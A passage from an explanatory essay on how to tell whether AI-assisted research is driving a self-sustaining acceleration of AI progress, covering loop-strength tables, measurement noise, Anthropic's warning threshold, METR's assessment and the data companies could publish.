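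A rising pace would be harder to interpret, because a loop that eventually settles also speeds up at first. The table shows what would happen if a loop of a given strength switched on all at once. It assumes that training compute keeps growing fourfold a year and outside research inputs threefold, that the return to research is 1, and that doubling research effort doubles the speed of algorithmic progress. The pace of overall progress before the loop switches on is set to 1.

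| Loop strength | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 64 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 2.9 | Already infinite | – | – |

With a strength of 0.5, the pace rises by 0.6 in the first year and 0.3 in the second, so it is visibly leveling off. With a strength of 0.8, it rises by about 1.8 in each year, so an observer would see no sign of a limit, although one is close. At or above the threshold, the pace rises by more each year.

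The timing depends on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If duplication meant that doubling research effort raised the speed of progress by only 23%, everything in the table would take about 3.3 times as long. A self-sustaining loop could then look much like a limited one for more than a year. In practice, AI's contribution also builds up gradually, which would make the two even harder to tell apart.

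### Why a short record cannot settle the shape

Ord points out that no measurement over a limited period can show whether a curve reaches infinity, because that depends on the curve's whole future course. If we assume the usual equation, dA/dt = kA^p, a few measurements are enough to estimate p and predict the rest of the curve. But that prediction depends mostly on the assumed equation, since other equations can match the same data and then behave completely differently.

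A growth rate can keep rising without leading to a singularity. Suppose a measure of AI capability, A, is growing by 10% a month after one month, 20% after two and 30% after three. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, A grows as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. That is faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite at every date.

Suppose the second figure was wrong and the true rate after two months was 15%. Rates of 10%, 15% and 30% fit a curve whose growth rate after t months is 0.3/(4 − t), which reaches infinity at the end of the fourth month. The original figures would also fit a process that speeds up to 30% a month and stays there. An error of five percentage points in one month is enough to make these futures indistinguishable, and few measures of AI progress are precise enough to rule out such an error.

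A loop can also look weak for a while and become explosive later, because rapid growth at one stage can make up for slow growth at another. Ord therefore treats a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as some evidence against. He also recommends looking at how the elasticity is changing, and at how quickly and how far generation times can fall.

Noise is the biggest problem near the threshold. With outside inputs fixed, each tripling of A lowers the growth rate by about 10% in a loop with p at 0.9 and raises it by about 12% in a loop with p at 1.1. A has to triple about three times before one growth rate is twice the other, which would take around three years at one tripling a year. METR's estimate for Anthropic allowed for a speed-up of anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times, so the upper end was more than twice the lower. With measurements that imprecise,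 it might take years of data to tell which side of the threshold a loop was on.

Anthropic has already had a similar problem with its own warning threshold. According to Cotra, the company's safety policy treats the threshold as met if overall progress is twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that it already has, and METR found it plausible that the company had crossed it by mid-July. All of them were looking at figures close to 2, and their disagreement is smaller than the measurement error, so a precise cut-off can't resolve it.

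But we can judge whether the next two years will be dangerous without knowing the long-run shape of progress. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their condition describes the present strength of the loop, which could later weaken, and that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable. A loop that speeds progress up fivefold and then settles counts mathematically as bottlenecked, but it would leave governments and safety researchers little time to react. A measured acceleration would therefore deserve attention, even though Ord's limit is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of infinity.

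### What companies could publish

Much of the uncertainty is about basic figures that AI companies already have. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like companies to share, most of which would reveal little about how any particular model works. These are the items most relevant to the strength of the loop.

| Data requested | What it would help to establish | What outsiders have now |
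|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving | Few and uncertain estimates |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales | Whether new methods depend on larger models | Some evidence that they do |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth in human research effort | Mostly total staff numbers |
| Experiment compute by research area | How much experiments limit progress | Rough shares for a few developers |
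| Compute used to run AI for research | How much of the research budget goes on AI | Almost nothing |
| Total research spending, with an index of prices | Growth in total research effort | Some company filings, but no record over time |
| Controlled trials of more capable AI | Research gained per unit of capability | Surveys and staff reports |
| Results of AI working alone on real training problems | Which work AI can take over | Benchmarks with mixed results |
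| Spending on data | Whether data is a bottleneck | Very few estimates |

Cunningham and colleagues ask for a price index because computing gets cheaper every year while wages don't, so a company's total spending is a poor measure of how much more research it is buying. They also suggest structured interviews with staff about where AI remains weak. In their view, the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how companies divide research spending between people, data and compute, and how much AI contributes when measured directly, such as by the share of technical advances it produces.

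Controlled trials would probably do the most to separate the two views, because they could measure how strongly research effort responds to better AI. That response is the hardest part of the loop to measure, and the two views differ on its trend. A company could randomly assign newer or older models to research teams, give every team the same amount of compute, and compare their progress. Repeating the trial with each major model would show whether the gain per point of model capability was rising or levelling off.

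The number of teams a company would need depends heavily on how far apart the two models are. Suppose skill and luck typically make one team's results about 50% better or worse than another's. To distinguish a gain of 15% from one of 9% using models one ECI point apart, the company would need more than 500 teams in each group. With models ten points apart, the same rates multiply research effort by 4.5 and 2.5, and the company would need only about six teams per group. But a ten-point gap would average over any recent change, so a five-point gap, with about 22 teams per group, might be the best compromise.

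Such a trial could still exaggerate the gain from a new model, because researchers who are used to it might struggle with an old one. A trial lasting a few weeks would also provide little evidence about whether AI can choose a good research direction for the following year.

The result would be much more useful alongside training compute figures for recent models, which would narrow the estimates of how fast algorithms are improving. Current estimates imply a threshold anywhere from 7% to 42% per point, so a company could measure a gain of 12% quite precisely and still not know whether its loop was self-sustaining.

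Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold these figures than to withhold the evidence in METR's assessment, most of which Anthropic removed because it could help competitors. A competitor would learn how much faster teams work with a new model, but not how to build one. A company that still objected could give the figures to an independent evaluator and let it publish only the growth rates.
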